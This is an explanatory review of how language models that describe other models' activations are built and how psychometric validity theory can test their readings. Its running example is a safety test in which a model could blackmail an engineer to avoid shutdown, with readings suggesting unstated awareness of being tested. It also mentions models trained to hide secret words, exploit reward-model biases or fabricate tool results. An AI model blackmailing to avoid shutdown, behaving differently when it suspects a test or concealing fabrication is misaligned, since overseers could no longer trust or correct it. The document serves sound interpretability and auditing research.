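# Validating Language Models That Describe Neural Activations in Words

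## How activation explainers work and why their output is hard to check

An activation explainer is a language model that takes in the internal activations of another language model, the target model, and describes them in words or answers questions about them. Researchers build explainers because activations are long lists of numbers that no one can read directly, and because a model's written output may leave out things that shaped its behavior. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes using one in Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Some of the explainer's descriptions suggested that the model had recognized a safety test without mentioning this in its answer. Explainers need validation because such descriptions read well whether or not they are right, and usually nobody knows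 what the activation really contained.

### Activations, probes and sparse autoencoders

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, typically a list of thousands of numbers. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. At each layer, a component called attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a small feed-forward network (the MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. The layer adds both results to the vector that was already there. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals:

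$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the running vector after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the same vector after attention has added its output. For explainers, an activation is the value of this vector at one layer and one token position. Because attention moves information forward, the activation at the last word of a paragraph can carry traces of the whole paragraph. It can also carry information that isn't in the text, such as a fact stored in the model's weights.

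The most common tool for reading activations is the probe, a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train on labelled examples to predict one property. To build a probe for whether a sentence is positive or negative, they collect activations from many sentences of both kinds and fit a direction in the vector space that separates them. High accuracy shows that the property can be decoded from the activation, but not that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues point out that an activation can hold leftovers from earlier processing that later layers never use. A probe also covers only the property researchers chose to train it on.

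A sparse autoencoder (SAE), which is trained without labeled data, converts an activation into a much longer vector in which almost every entry is zero, then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of the few features that remain active. Training penalizes both the rebuilding error and the total size of the active entries. The features have no names, so a person or another language model has to guess a label for each one from the passages that activate it most strongly.

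### Patching an activation into an untrained model

In early 2024 two groups tried using the language model itself as the decoder. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) runs the target model on a source text and saves the activation of interest. It then runs the same model, or a different one, on a second prompt that contains a placeholder token, and at a chosen layer replaces the placeholder's vector with the saved activation. The second prompt is written to lead the model to put that activation into words. One version is a string of repetitions ("cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?"), after which a model tends to name whatever was inserted at the question mark. *SelfIE* (Chen, Vondrick and Mao, 2024) used a closely related method to have a model explain its own hidden vectors.

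The method could show things that probes could not. When Ghandeharioun and colleagues decoded the final token of "Alexander the Great" layer by layer, the output moved from "Great Britain" through "the Great Depression" before it identified Alexander. But they also warned that the computation after the patch can add information, so the output does not prove that the activation held everything the output mentions. This warning applies to every explainer built since. For example, a model that receives a vector for Alexander can mention Macedonia because it learned the association in training, even if the vector does not encode it.

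Untrained decoding is also often brittle in practice, because the model was never trained on inputs with a mid-layer activation in place of a word.

### Activation oracles

The obvious remedy was to train the decoder, but no one had a collection of activations with correct descriptions attached. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2026; first circulated in 2024) created one by putting known content in the prompt. The researchers place an instruction before an ordinary question, as in "Imagine you are a pirate. What color is the sky?", and record the target model's activations as it processes the text. Another language model, OpenAI's o1-preview, writes question-answer pairs about the instruction and what follows from it, such as "How will the assistant speak?" with the answer "Like a pirate". The decoder, which starts as a copy of the target model, receives the activations and the question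 and learns to produce the answer. The dataset had 16,732 examples.

Activations recorded over the words of the instruction contain those words almost directly, so a decoder could succeed by copying them. Pan and colleagues therefore withheld these activations in part of the training data and supplied only those from the ordinary question, to which attention had carried weaker information about the pirate persona. On hidden personas absent from the training data, their decoder beat SelfIE by about 76 percentage points.

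Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, widened the training and gave the resulting models their name. The prompt to an activation oracle consists of a layer number, a row of placeholder tokens and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, the software adds each recorded activation $v_i$ to the oracle's own hidden state $h_i$ at the matching placeholder:

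$$h'_i = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \cdot \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}$$

The division removes the activation's length, and the multiplication gives it the length of the oracle's own state at that position. Activations from different layers, which can differ greatly in size, therefore have a comparable strength when they are added. However, the oracle receives only the activation's direction. Karvonen and colleagues added the vector instead of overwriting the placeholder because overwriting made activations grow excessively during training.

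The oracle's training data consisted of about a million examples of three types: the LatentQA questions, seven existing classification datasets reworded as yes-or-no questions, and a task in which the oracle predicts up to 20 tokens that came before or after the recorded activations. The last task needs no human or machine labels because the answers are in the text itself. Training an oracle for Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, took only 10 hours on one high-end graphics processor.

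Later work changed both the training data and the activations that oracles receive. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, argue that many LatentQA questions ask for details that the activations may not contain, which teaches an oracle to guess or to stay vague. To make their replacement data, Claude Sonnet 4.6 splits a passage of the target model's written reasoning in two and writes a question about the later part that is hard to answer from the earlier text alone. This dataset raised the score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance, and the full set of changes raised it to 0.435. The paper reports that the improved oracles still hallucinate often. More recent oracles also receive far more of the target's internal state. The one in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), built on Qwen3.6-27B, takes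 activations from every layer of the target and patches them into the corresponding layers of the oracle.

### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) compresses an activation and rebuilds it, without using questions and answers. It works like a sparse autoencoder, except that an English description takes the place of the code, according to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026). Its verbalizer is a language model with the same architecture as the target. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt in which the activation replaces the embedding of one special token, and it writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor is a copy of the target cut off after the layer that produced the activation. It receives only the description, and a learned linear map with an offset turns its state at the last token into an estimate of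 the original activation.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train the two halves together to minimize the average squared distance between the original and the rebuilt vector:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \mathcal{H}}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim AV(\cdot \mid h)} \left[ \lVert h - AR(z) \rVert_2^2 \right]$$

In this formula $h$ is an activation drawn from a large body of text, $z$ is a description that the verbalizer $AV$ samples for it, and $AR(z)$ is the reconstructor's estimate. The researchers first scale every activation to length 1, so an NLA, like an oracle, has no access to the activation's size. They report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

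$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_{h \sim \mathcal{H}}\, \lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert_2^2}$$

The denominator is the error from always predicting the mean activation $\bar{h}$. A system with this same error scores 0, and perfect recovery scores 1. An FVE of 0.7 means 30 percent of the baseline error remains.

The researchers start with supervised training, because a verbalizer that is only a copy of the target model writes nonsense when given a mid-layer activation as a token embedding. They cut text snippets at random points and record the activation at the last token. They then give Claude Opus 4.5 the text, without the activation, and ask it to list the features that a language model would be using at that point to predict what comes next. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a critical discussion of the method, puts the number of snippets at around 500,000. The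 verbalizer learns to produce Claude's summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. The pair reaches an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4.

The next stage is reinforcement learning. The verbalizer samples descriptions of an activation and gets a higher reward when the reconstruction error is smaller, while the reconstructor takes an ordinary regression step on the same descriptions. A penalty limits how far the verbalizer's output distribution can drift. The NLAs for three Claude models ended training with an FVE between 0.6 and 0.8. Chalnev had independently developed a very similar system, Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles, which also starts with supervised training and then uses reinforcement learning on reconstruction.

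### What the training signals reward

| | Activation oracle | Natural language autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Input | One or more activations and a question | One activation in a fixed prompt |
| Training target | A reference answer or neighboring text | The original activation |
| Where the target comes from | The text that the target model processed, or labels for that text | The target model's own computation |
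| Where the wording comes from | Machine-written answers, class labels, text corpora | Machine-written summaries, then any wording that lowers the error |

An oracle's answer of "like a pirate" scores the same whether the oracle detected a persona in the activation or recovered the words of the prompt and inferred the answer from them. Karvonen and colleagues also did not train their oracles to express uncertainty, and found that the models frequently answered even when confidence was low. For many questions, the correct response is that the activation does not contain the answer, but the original training data did not teach the oracles to say this.

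Reconstruction has the advantage of a target that the researchers actually measured, but it rewards neither truth nor readability. The verbalizer only needs to write something from which the reconstructor can approximate the vector, so a false sentence is not penalized if the reconstructor ignores it or gets the right general topic from it. In early runs without the supervised start, some of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' NLAs degenerated into garbled text while their FVE rose. The finished system's readable English is therefore due in good part to summaries that Claude wrote without access to any activation, and a high reconstruction score does not show that the individual statements are correct.

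### One reading and its possible origins

A case from the Claude Opus 4.6 audit shows why an explainer's output is hard to check. One of Anthropic's safety tests measures whether the model will blackmail an engineer named Kyle after learning that he is going to have it shut down and is having an affair. In one transcript the model declined, and its written reasoning contained no hint that it took the scenario for a test. However, the NLA's description of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Each explainer output counts as one reading, and this reading amounts to a statement that the model suspects it is being tested.

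The reading may be right. In that case the activation encoded the model's suspicion and the verbalizer put it into words.

But the scenario looks staged to anyone who reads it. A verbalizer that recovers the gist of the input from the activation could call the situation constructed even if the target model never drew that conclusion. Researchers call this text inversion, and it happens at least partially, since NLA descriptions sometimes quote sentences from the input word for word.

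An explanation can also draw on the explainer's own knowledge. An explainer is usually a copy of the target, so it has the same general knowledge of what AI safety tests look like. Anthropic's summary of the oracle research gives the hypothetical example of a target model that has represented several traits of a user but has not inferred that the user is Irish. An oracle trained to predict demographics might make that inference itself, and its answer would be correct about the user but wrong about the target model. Similarly, a verbalizer could report a suspicion when the target's activations held only a few cues about Kyle. Training the verbalizer first on Claude's summaries may add to this problem, because the summaries were guesses about what a model would be attending to, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that they introduce unknown biases.

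The question put to an oracle can supply the content of its answer. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes an experiment that asked an oracle, "Does the model believe it is in evaluation or in deployment?" The wording introduces the idea of an evaluation and offers only two answers. Since an oracle may favor the option it read last, the experimenters asked in both orders and averaged the results. Averaging corrects for order, but not for the suggestion that the model has any belief about this. Bauer and colleagues found another bias, in which oracles built on Qwen models frequently answer "No" to yes-or-no questions whatever the question is.

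Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that an unprompted description is stronger evidence because no leading question shaped it, and they are right about leading questions. But an NLA still works from a prompt. Theirs tells the verbalizer that it is an AI researcher "conducting an important investigation", which could conceivably make its descriptions more likely to mention tests. The other sources of error also remain and can combine, for instance when a verbalizer recovers part of the text and then reasons about it, and the resulting sentence would be the same in every case.

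### Confabulation

Confabulation is fluent, specific content in a reading, unsupported by the activation or its source text. For a passage about Korean historical records, an NLA produced the claim that the text mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real chronicle that the passage did not name. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues questioned an oracle about a transcript on bypassing electronic locks. Its answer was that the string "C4YOURSELF" was there because it would stick in users' minds, like a brand name, though nothing in the transcript suggested this. The explainer produces plausible text where it lacks information, as language models do elsewhere, and the term does not imply an intention to deceive.

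A reading can be faulty without being a confabulation. The inference about the Irish user is supported by the text but still misreports the target model. Readings can also leave things out; *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) describes them as sometimes incomplete and sometimes inaccurate. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes whether a concept is present in an activation from whether the oracle can express it. If a reading of the blackmail transcript didn't mention a test, the model could still have suspected one.

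Statements about the input are easy to check: anyone can look up whether the transcript mentions an engineer named Kyle. A statement that the model suspects it is being tested can't be checked this way, because the model's beliefs are not observable. A single explanation often contains both kinds of statement, and the accurate details about Kyle can make the claim about suspicion more convincing than the evidence warrants.

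## Saying exactly what a reading is supposed to measure

Psychologists faced this problem long before language models existed. Nobody can observe anxiety or intelligence directly, so a test of either can't be checked against known correct values. In the early 1950s, a committee of the American Psychological Association worked out what evidence a test needs before publication. Two of its members, Cronbach and Meehl (1955), explained the reasoning behind one part of the committee's answer in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. They defined a construct as an attribute that researchers postulate and expect test performance to reflect. A target model's suspicion that it is being tested is a construct in this sense, so an explainer that reports it needs the same kind of defense as an anxiety test.

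### Constructs and the predictions that define them

Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. There is nothing to dispute until someone interprets this correlation by saying that the test measures proneness to anxiety. The test might instead measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would also sweat over a failed exam. If further results show that the scores correlate 0.68 with an established anxiety scale and hardly at all with social class or vocational aims, anxiety is the better explanation.

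A construct gets its meaning from a set of such predictions, which Cronbach and Meehl call a nomological network. The network links the construct to observations and to other constructs. A network for suspicion of testing might predict that suspicion rises when a scenario contains implausible coincidences, and that a suspicious model behaves more cautiously than it does in ordinary use. It should also predict where suspicion will not appear, such as when a model helps a user with a short story about an AI safety exam. The model is reading about tests but has no particular reason to suspect that it is being tested.

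Data can't settle a dispute about the network if the researchers mean different things by the same term. Suppose one researcher uses "evaluation awareness" for any internal trace of artificial-looking text, while another uses it only for a belief that changes behavior. The same experiment can then convince one and not the other, without either making a mistake.

The network can also give us reason to doubt a result that looks too good. Cronbach and Meehl note that an intelligence test item that correlates 0.95 with age among schoolchildren would be suspect, because bright younger children should sometimes outperform older ones. Similarly, a target model presumably fails to recognize some tests and wrongly suspects that some real conversations are tests. If an explainer reported suspicion in every test transcript and in no real conversation, it would more likely be detecting the format of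 the transcripts than the model's suspicion.

They wanted researchers to estimate a degree of validity instead of declaring a test valid. In their example, creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, but scores on a supposed creativity test correlate 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge and 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires some creativity. Squaring the correlations gives rough limits on the share of reliable variation that comes from creativity:

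$$0.60^2 = 0.36 \;\le\; \text{share} \;\le\; 1 - 0.40^2 = 0.84$$

Applying this arithmetic directly to suspicion would mislead researchers. A staged-looking scenario is a legitimate cause of suspicion, so the correlation between the readings and staged-looking text is not all error. To find out how much of it is error, researchers need cases where a scenario looks staged but causes no suspicion, or the reverse.

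### Interpretation, use and causation

*Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) defines validity as a judgment of how well evidence and theory support the interpretations and actions based on a score. Validity therefore applies to the conclusions people draw from a test, not to the test itself. Messick used "score" broadly enough to include verbal reports, so the definition also covers an explainer's sentences. On this view, researchers can validate only a particular interpretation of an NLA's output, for a given target model and kind of text.

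Messick named two general threats to validity. A test can be too narrow and miss part of the construct, or its scores can vary for reasons unrelated to the construct. Both apply to the blackmail transcript. Anthropic's NLAs each read a single layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network, so they could miss suspicion that the target represents elsewhere. The second threat includes what Messick calls construct-irrelevant easiness, as when students answer questions about a passage correctly because they already knew the passage. Text inversion would help a verbalizer in the same way.

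Messick also counted the consequences of using a test as part of its validity. On his view, if auditors clear a model because no reading mentions suspicion, but the explainer missed suspicion that was there, the resulting harm counts against the validity of that use. Cizek objects in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use* that this merges two incompatible concerns, what a score means and whether people should act on it. His separation is practical for explainers because even an inaccurate reading can lead an auditor to a transcript worth examining.

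In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) proposed a much simpler definition. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. They thought validity theory had focused too much on meaning and correlation, and should instead be about what exists and what causes what. Under their definition, a reading of suspicion is valid only if the target model has a state of suspicion and changes in the strength of that state change the readings. Researchers can test the causal requirement more directly in a language model than in a person, because they can edit the model's activations. The requirement that the attribute exist is harder to meet. If the target holds separate traces of several implausible details but nothing that combines them into a conclusion, a reading of suspicion is invalid, however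 well such readings identify test transcripts.

This definition doesn't tell a researcher how to find out whether the attribute exists, which in practice takes the kind of evidence Cronbach and Meehl describe. Readings that respond to writing style as well as suspicion would still satisfy the definition, so Messick's worry about irrelevant variation remains. But Borsboom and colleagues are right that a pattern of correlations is not enough when no one has shown that there is anything to measure.

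These ideas reached computer science largely through Jacobs and Wallach's *Measurement and Fairness* (2021), which applied them to systems that score people on unobservable properties, such as a defendant's risk of reoffending. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) applies the ideas to psychological research with language models and treats validity as an argument for one interpretation of the scores. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) proposes formal measurement models to remedy benchmarks' unreliable estimates of ability, and *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) argues for the requirement in its title. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) extends the approach to AI agents and finds that construct validity has received little attention in AI evaluation. These last four papers are mainly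 about scoring what models do, not about instruments that read their activations.

### Four claims that one sentence can make

The NLA's phrase about "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me" could support any of four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Subject of the claim | Claim about the blackmail transcript | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Input text | The scenario contains details that look staged | The transcript itself |
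| Decodable information | The activation distinguishes staged from ordinary scenarios | A decoder that succeeds on new scenarios |
| Use | The target relies on this information when it declines to blackmail Kyle | A change in the response after researchers remove or alter the information |
| Belief or disposition | The target thinks it is in a test and will act accordingly | Correct predictions of its behavior in new situations, including ones where rival explanations predict something else |

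A detail in the text may be missing from a particular activation, because the model does not have to carry every word forward. An activation can also contain information that is not in the text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes models fine-tuned to conceal the word "moon", "ship" or "snow". The models received the same prompts, which contained none of these words, yet an NLA's descriptions of their activations named each model's own secret word at 14 to 27 percent of positions. The differences between the descriptions must have come from the activations, but they do not show what the models were doing with the word at those positions.

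In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) give an unusually clear example of the gap between information that can be decoded from a model and information the model uses. They trained small transformers to predict which bracket closes next in strings of nested brackets such as ([{}]). The nesting depth after each bracket can be computed from the text, and in this example it runs 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0. A probe could recover depth from the models' activations, with a correlation of 0.67 between predicted and true values on harder versions of the task. But when the researchers removed the direction that encoded depth, accuracy on these versions did not fall. When they instead blocked the attention link from a closing bracket to its matching opener, accuracy on distant pairs fell by 0.967 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with only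 0.014 when they blocked a random link.

An explainer that output "the model is tracking a nesting depth of three" would therefore be right about the text and the activation's contents, but would suggest the wrong explanation of how the model chooses its answer. However, the models had only two layers, and further experiments suggested that the depth and distance information did help direct attention. Removing information at one place tests only whether the model needs it there, so a null result does not rule out use elsewhere.

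Showing that a model uses a representation does not show that it holds a corresponding belief. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited an NLA's description from "even numbers are rewarded" to "penalized", turned the difference into a vector and added it to the target's activations. The target's outputs changed, which they took as evidence of an underlying belief. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld reply that the outputs would have changed in the same way if the vector had acted on a representation of the task instructions, or on a plain disposition toward some outputs. Their objection is sound, and it also applies to claims that a target suspects it is being tested, because a state that merely encodes how artificial a prompt looks could influence the response without the target reaching that conclusion.

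### Why a model may not use decodable information

The standard check is a removal test developed by Elazar and colleagues, which *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) summarizes. Researchers find the direction that a probe uses to read a property, delete it from the activations and measure how much performance drops. Barez and colleagues express the loss as a necessity score:

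$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{\text{average performance after removal}}{\text{average performance of the intact model}}$$

Researchers remove information by replacing the activations of the part under study with reference values. Suppose the target declines to blackmail Kyle in 90 of 100 runs, but in only 45 of 100 after researchers remove the information that the scenario looks staged. The necessity score is then 0.5.

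One reason for low scores is that properties are correlated. Many English words belong almost exclusively to one grammatical category, so a probe for grammatical category can succeed by recognizing words, even if the model has no separate representation of grammar. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) use this case in *Beyond Decodability* to explain why accuracy alone is hard to interpret. They also probed a speech model and recovered the speaker's identity with 94.5 percent accuracy and the speech sounds with 70.3 percent, but these figures don't show which property matters more in the model. Their alternative is to reverse the probe, rebuilding the activations from known properties and measuring how much the error grows when one property is left out. This measures how much a property contributes to an activation but, as they acknowledge, not what the model does with it.

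Information can also be present in activations that later computation no longer uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision models that count objects in an image. In the final layer, the count was easy to decode from the vectors at the objects' positions, but changing those vectors had no effect on the answer, apparently because attention had stopped moving information from there to the position that produces the answer. In the middle layers, changing the vectors did affect the answer, even though probes could barely decode the count from them. A decoder's failure to find information is therefore weak evidence that the model isn't using it.

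Even a direction that does affect behavior may have a different role from the one its label suggests. In *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), a small language model scored below chance on a task with repeated names, and a decodable direction marked whether a name had appeared before. Subtracting that direction once lowered accuracy from 0.317 to 0.290, and subtracting four times as much lowered it to 0.230. If the direction had been causing the errors, removing it should have raised accuracy.

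The size of the gap depends on the model. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found that hierarchical relations between concepts were decodable in all four language models it tested. The corresponding directions also had a fairly strong influence on word predictions in the two Llama models, but often had little in Qwen3 14B. Researchers who have shown that one target model uses a piece of information therefore can't assume that another model uses it too.

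### From one reading to a decision

Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, complained that the literature explained how to collect each kind of evidence but not which kinds a particular case requires. He proposed writing out the reasoning from score to conclusion as a chain of inferences, each with its assumptions, and then testing the most doubtful assumptions. His example is an algebra test that places students in either calculus or a remedial course. Using the test this way assumes that it measures the right skills and, less obviously, that the remedial course helps. If the course doesn't help, even a perfectly accurate test is of little use for placement.

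Kane distinguishes generalization to similar observations, extrapolation to things unlike those observed, theory-based explanation, and decisions. Later versions of his framework begin with a scoring step. For the blackmail transcript, the chain might look like this:

| Inference | What it assumes | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The NLA's phrase counts as a report that the target suspects a test | A coding rule fixed in advance, and agreement among those who apply it |
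| Generalization | Another sample, a nearby token or a retrained NLA would give the same result | Repeated readings |
| Extrapolation to the activation | The content came from the activation and not from the NLA's prompt or general knowledge | Activations with known content, and controls that withhold or swap the activation |
| Explanation by use | The information contributed to the target's refusal | Interventions on the activation |
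| Explanation by belief | The target had concluded that it was in a test | Agreement with other measures of suspicion, low association with measures of other properties, and correct predictions of behavior |
| Decision | Auditors should give the refusal less weight as evidence of safe behavior | The costs of both kinds of error, and evidence that readings improve auditors' decisions |

Even the scoring step is open to doubt, because the phrase "designed to manipulate me" does not mention a test. A hostile user could equally have written such a scenario, and a model that suspects this might decline for reasons that would also apply outside a test.

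Kane warned that without such a plan, researchers tend to choose whatever evidence is easiest to collect. For explainers, that is often a reconstruction score or a check of readings against the input text, neither of which shows that the target believes anything. The belief inference is currently the weakest. Anthropic's experiments on test awareness moved the NLA's readings in the expected direction, but Šekrst and Geld point out that a state encoding the artificiality of the prompts would have produced the same movement. Convergent evidence (agreement between different measures of suspicion) would not rule out that alternative if every measure also responded to artificial prompts. Researchers also need discriminant evidence, which is a low association with measures of properties that should be distinct. Psychologists examine both kinds of evidence together in a multitrait-multimethod matrix.

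Kane (2013) observes in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* that ambitious claims are more useful than modest ones but need more support. An auditor who can't defend the claim about belief can instead make a smaller one, that the activation carries information about how staged the scenario looks. That would be enough to justify writing a more realistic test, but not to conclude that the model declined to blackmail Kyle because it thought someone was watching.

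## Testing whether readings repeat

If an auditor runs the NLA on the blackmail transcript again, the new description may not mention a constructed scenario, because the verbalizer samples its words at random. Rewording the question or using another trained copy of the explainer could also change the result. Testing whether a reading holds up across these changes is the generalization step in Kane's chain of inferences, and it comes before asking whether the reading is right.

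### Reliability

Psychologists treat an observed score as the sum of a true score and an error, $X = T + E$. The true score is the average over many repetitions of the measurement, so "true" here means only repeatable. For an explainer, $X$ could be a rating from 0 to 10 of how strongly one description expresses suspicion. Reliability is the share of the variance across cases that comes from the true scores:

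$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(T)}{\mathrm{Var}(T) + \mathrm{Var}(E)}$$

If the errors in two rounds of measurement are unrelated, the correlation between the rounds estimates the share of variance that repeats. For example, if researchers read 100 transcripts twice and the two sets of ratings correlate at 0.6, about 60 percent of the variance repeats and 40 percent is noise.

Reliability limits how strongly readings can correlate with any other measure, because noise can't predict anything. The limit is the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Readings with a reliability of 0.6 and a behavioral measure with a reliability of 0.8 should correlate at most 0.69, even if both capture exactly the same property. A weak correlation may therefore mean that the readings are noisy rather than that they describe the wrong property.

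Measured reliability also depends on how much the test cases vary. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) simulated a language model that marks short answers against a checklist and gets 4.72 percent of its verdicts wrong. A standard reliability coefficient rose from 0.01 to 0.68 as the answers became more varied in quality, even though the error rate stayed the same. An explainer would similarly look more reliable on a mixture of obvious tests and ordinary conversations than on fifty versions of the blackmail scenario.

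An instrument can reliably show a difference between groups and still rank individuals badly. In the Stroop task, people name the ink color of a word that spells a different color, which slows nearly everyone down. Yet *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize* (Rouder, Kumar and Haaf, 2023) cites retest reliabilities of only 0.2 to 0.7 for popular tasks of this kind. NLA readings could likewise mention testing more often in tests than in real conversations and still rank the tests poorly by how suspicious they made the model.

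### Sources of variation

| Source | What changes between readings |
|---|---|
| Sampling | The random choice of words, with everything else fixed |
| Question wording | The phrasing of an oracle's question or an NLA's prompt |
| Token position | The place in the transcript where researchers record the activation |
| Layer | The depth in the target model |
| Training seed | The random numbers used in training, which give a different explainer from the same recipe |
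| Grader | The language model that turns a reading into a score, and its instructions |

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues fine-tuned NLA verbalizers to answer questions and found that simple rewording of the questions raised or lowered evaluation scores by about 10 points. One pair of wordings was "Why did the assistant answer with this?" and "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?" The second is a leading question, which probably explains some of the change in scores.

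In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) found a larger effect with a publicly released activation oracle. The target model, Qwen3-8B, was asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 meters away, and it usually recommended walking, which leaves the car at home. Jo recorded activations at the words that gave this recommendation in 16 responses, then changed only the question to the oracle. "What answer is this model going to give?" produced 2 correct answers, "What is the model recommending?" produced 7, and "Is the model going to say walk or drive?" produced 11. The oracle always chose its most probable next word, so repeating any one question would have given the same answers and would not have shown that they depended on the wording. The sample is small and covers one model and one layer, but an oracle's failure under one wording is weak evidence that an activation lacks the information.

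Karvonen and colleagues got better results from the activations of a whole prompt than from those of a single token on every evaluation except a game in which the target model hides a secret word. In that game, the token that opens the assistant's turn worked better alone. They note that an auditor without an answer key may find it hard to choose the best position to read.

To measure test awareness, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sample 50 random tokens per transcript and count the transcript as aware if the description of any token is positive. The result therefore depends on how many tokens they sample. If a grader wrongly flagged 1 percent of descriptions, independently of each other, it would flag $1 - 0.99^{50}$, or 39 percent, of transcripts with no awareness in them. Random sampling can also miss the relevant tokens. On the blackmail test, the NLA flagged fewer transcripts than a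 check for open statements about testing, apparently because those statements filled only a small part of responses thousands of tokens long.

Researchers trained a version of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed biases in reward models, which score a model's responses during training. NLAs trained on a layer just before this model's midpoint produced terms related to reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through did not, although they often mentioned individual biases. Both results could be accurate, because earlier work with other methods had also found the reward-related feature only at the earlier layer. Researchers should therefore report results for each layer separately instead of treating the difference as noise and averaging it out.

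The best layer can also differ from the one used in training. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained an NLA on layer 24 of Qwen3-8B. For six secret words, including "snow" and "moon", the NLA revealed the word more often when given an activation from an early layer.

Bazzani and Mossing trained every variant of their NLA three times with different seeds. In one evaluation, the target model has to look something up with a broken tool and makes up a result without admitting it. The researchers check whether the NLA's descriptions indicate that the model knows the result is fake. Scores varied so much between seeds that Bazzani and Mossing decided not to use this evaluation to compare NLA variants. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' main evaluations used one NLA for each Claude model, so they don't measure this variation.

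Two of Fraser-Taliente's coauthors graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with their automatic grader on 97 percent. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the descriptions expressed awareness. If only 5 percent did, a grader that marked every description negative would have agreed on 95 percent.

Related work on language models as judges suggests that the choice of grader can be the largest source of variation in scores. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three models judge the safety of 141 responses. The choice of judge contributed 43.8 percent of the variance in the estimated average score, and disagreements about particular responses added 16.7 percent. Repeated runs contributed less than 0.5 percent, but only because averaging over so many responses cancels most of their noise,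 which an auditor with one transcript can't do. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), rewording the grader's instructions changed the majority verdict on several of ten questions.

### Splitting the variance with a crossed study

Generalizability theory, which Cronbach helped develop, estimates how much each source of variation, or facet, affects the measurements. In a crossed design, researchers measure every case under every combination of facets so they can separate the facets' effects.

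For an activation oracle, a small study could use 40 transcripts, four wordings of the question, three oracles trained with different seeds and two samples of each answer. That makes 960 readings. Following the tutorial by Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, and replacing its models with seeds, the score of transcript $p$ under wording $q$, seed $s$ and sample $r$ is:

$$X_{pqsr} = \mu + \nu_p + \nu_q + \nu_s + \nu_{pq} + \nu_{ps} + \nu_{qs} + \nu_{pqs} + \nu_{r:pqs}$$

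The term $\nu_p$ is the stable difference between transcripts, which is the signal. A wording that raises every score equally appears in $\nu_q$, while a wording that changes which transcripts look most suspicious appears in $\nu_{pq}$. Standard software for mixed-effects models estimates the variance of each term. If the aim is to rank transcripts, only the terms that change their order count as error:

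$$\sigma^2_\delta = \frac{\sigma^2_{pq}}{n_q} + \frac{\sigma^2_{ps}}{n_s} + \frac{\sigma^2_{pqs}}{n_q n_s} + \frac{\sigma^2_{r:pqs}}{n_q n_s n_r}$$

Here each $n$ is the number of wordings, seeds or samples in the average. The generalizability coefficient is $\sigma^2_p / (\sigma^2_p + \sigma^2_\delta)$ and works like a reliability coefficient. When auditors compare scores with a fixed cutoff, shifts that affect every transcript also count as error, which lowers the coefficient.

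Once researchers have the variances, they can predict how well other designs would do. Kishore demonstrates this with simulated ratings of 120 short texts by language models:

| Wordings | Models | Runs | Ratings per text | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.84 |
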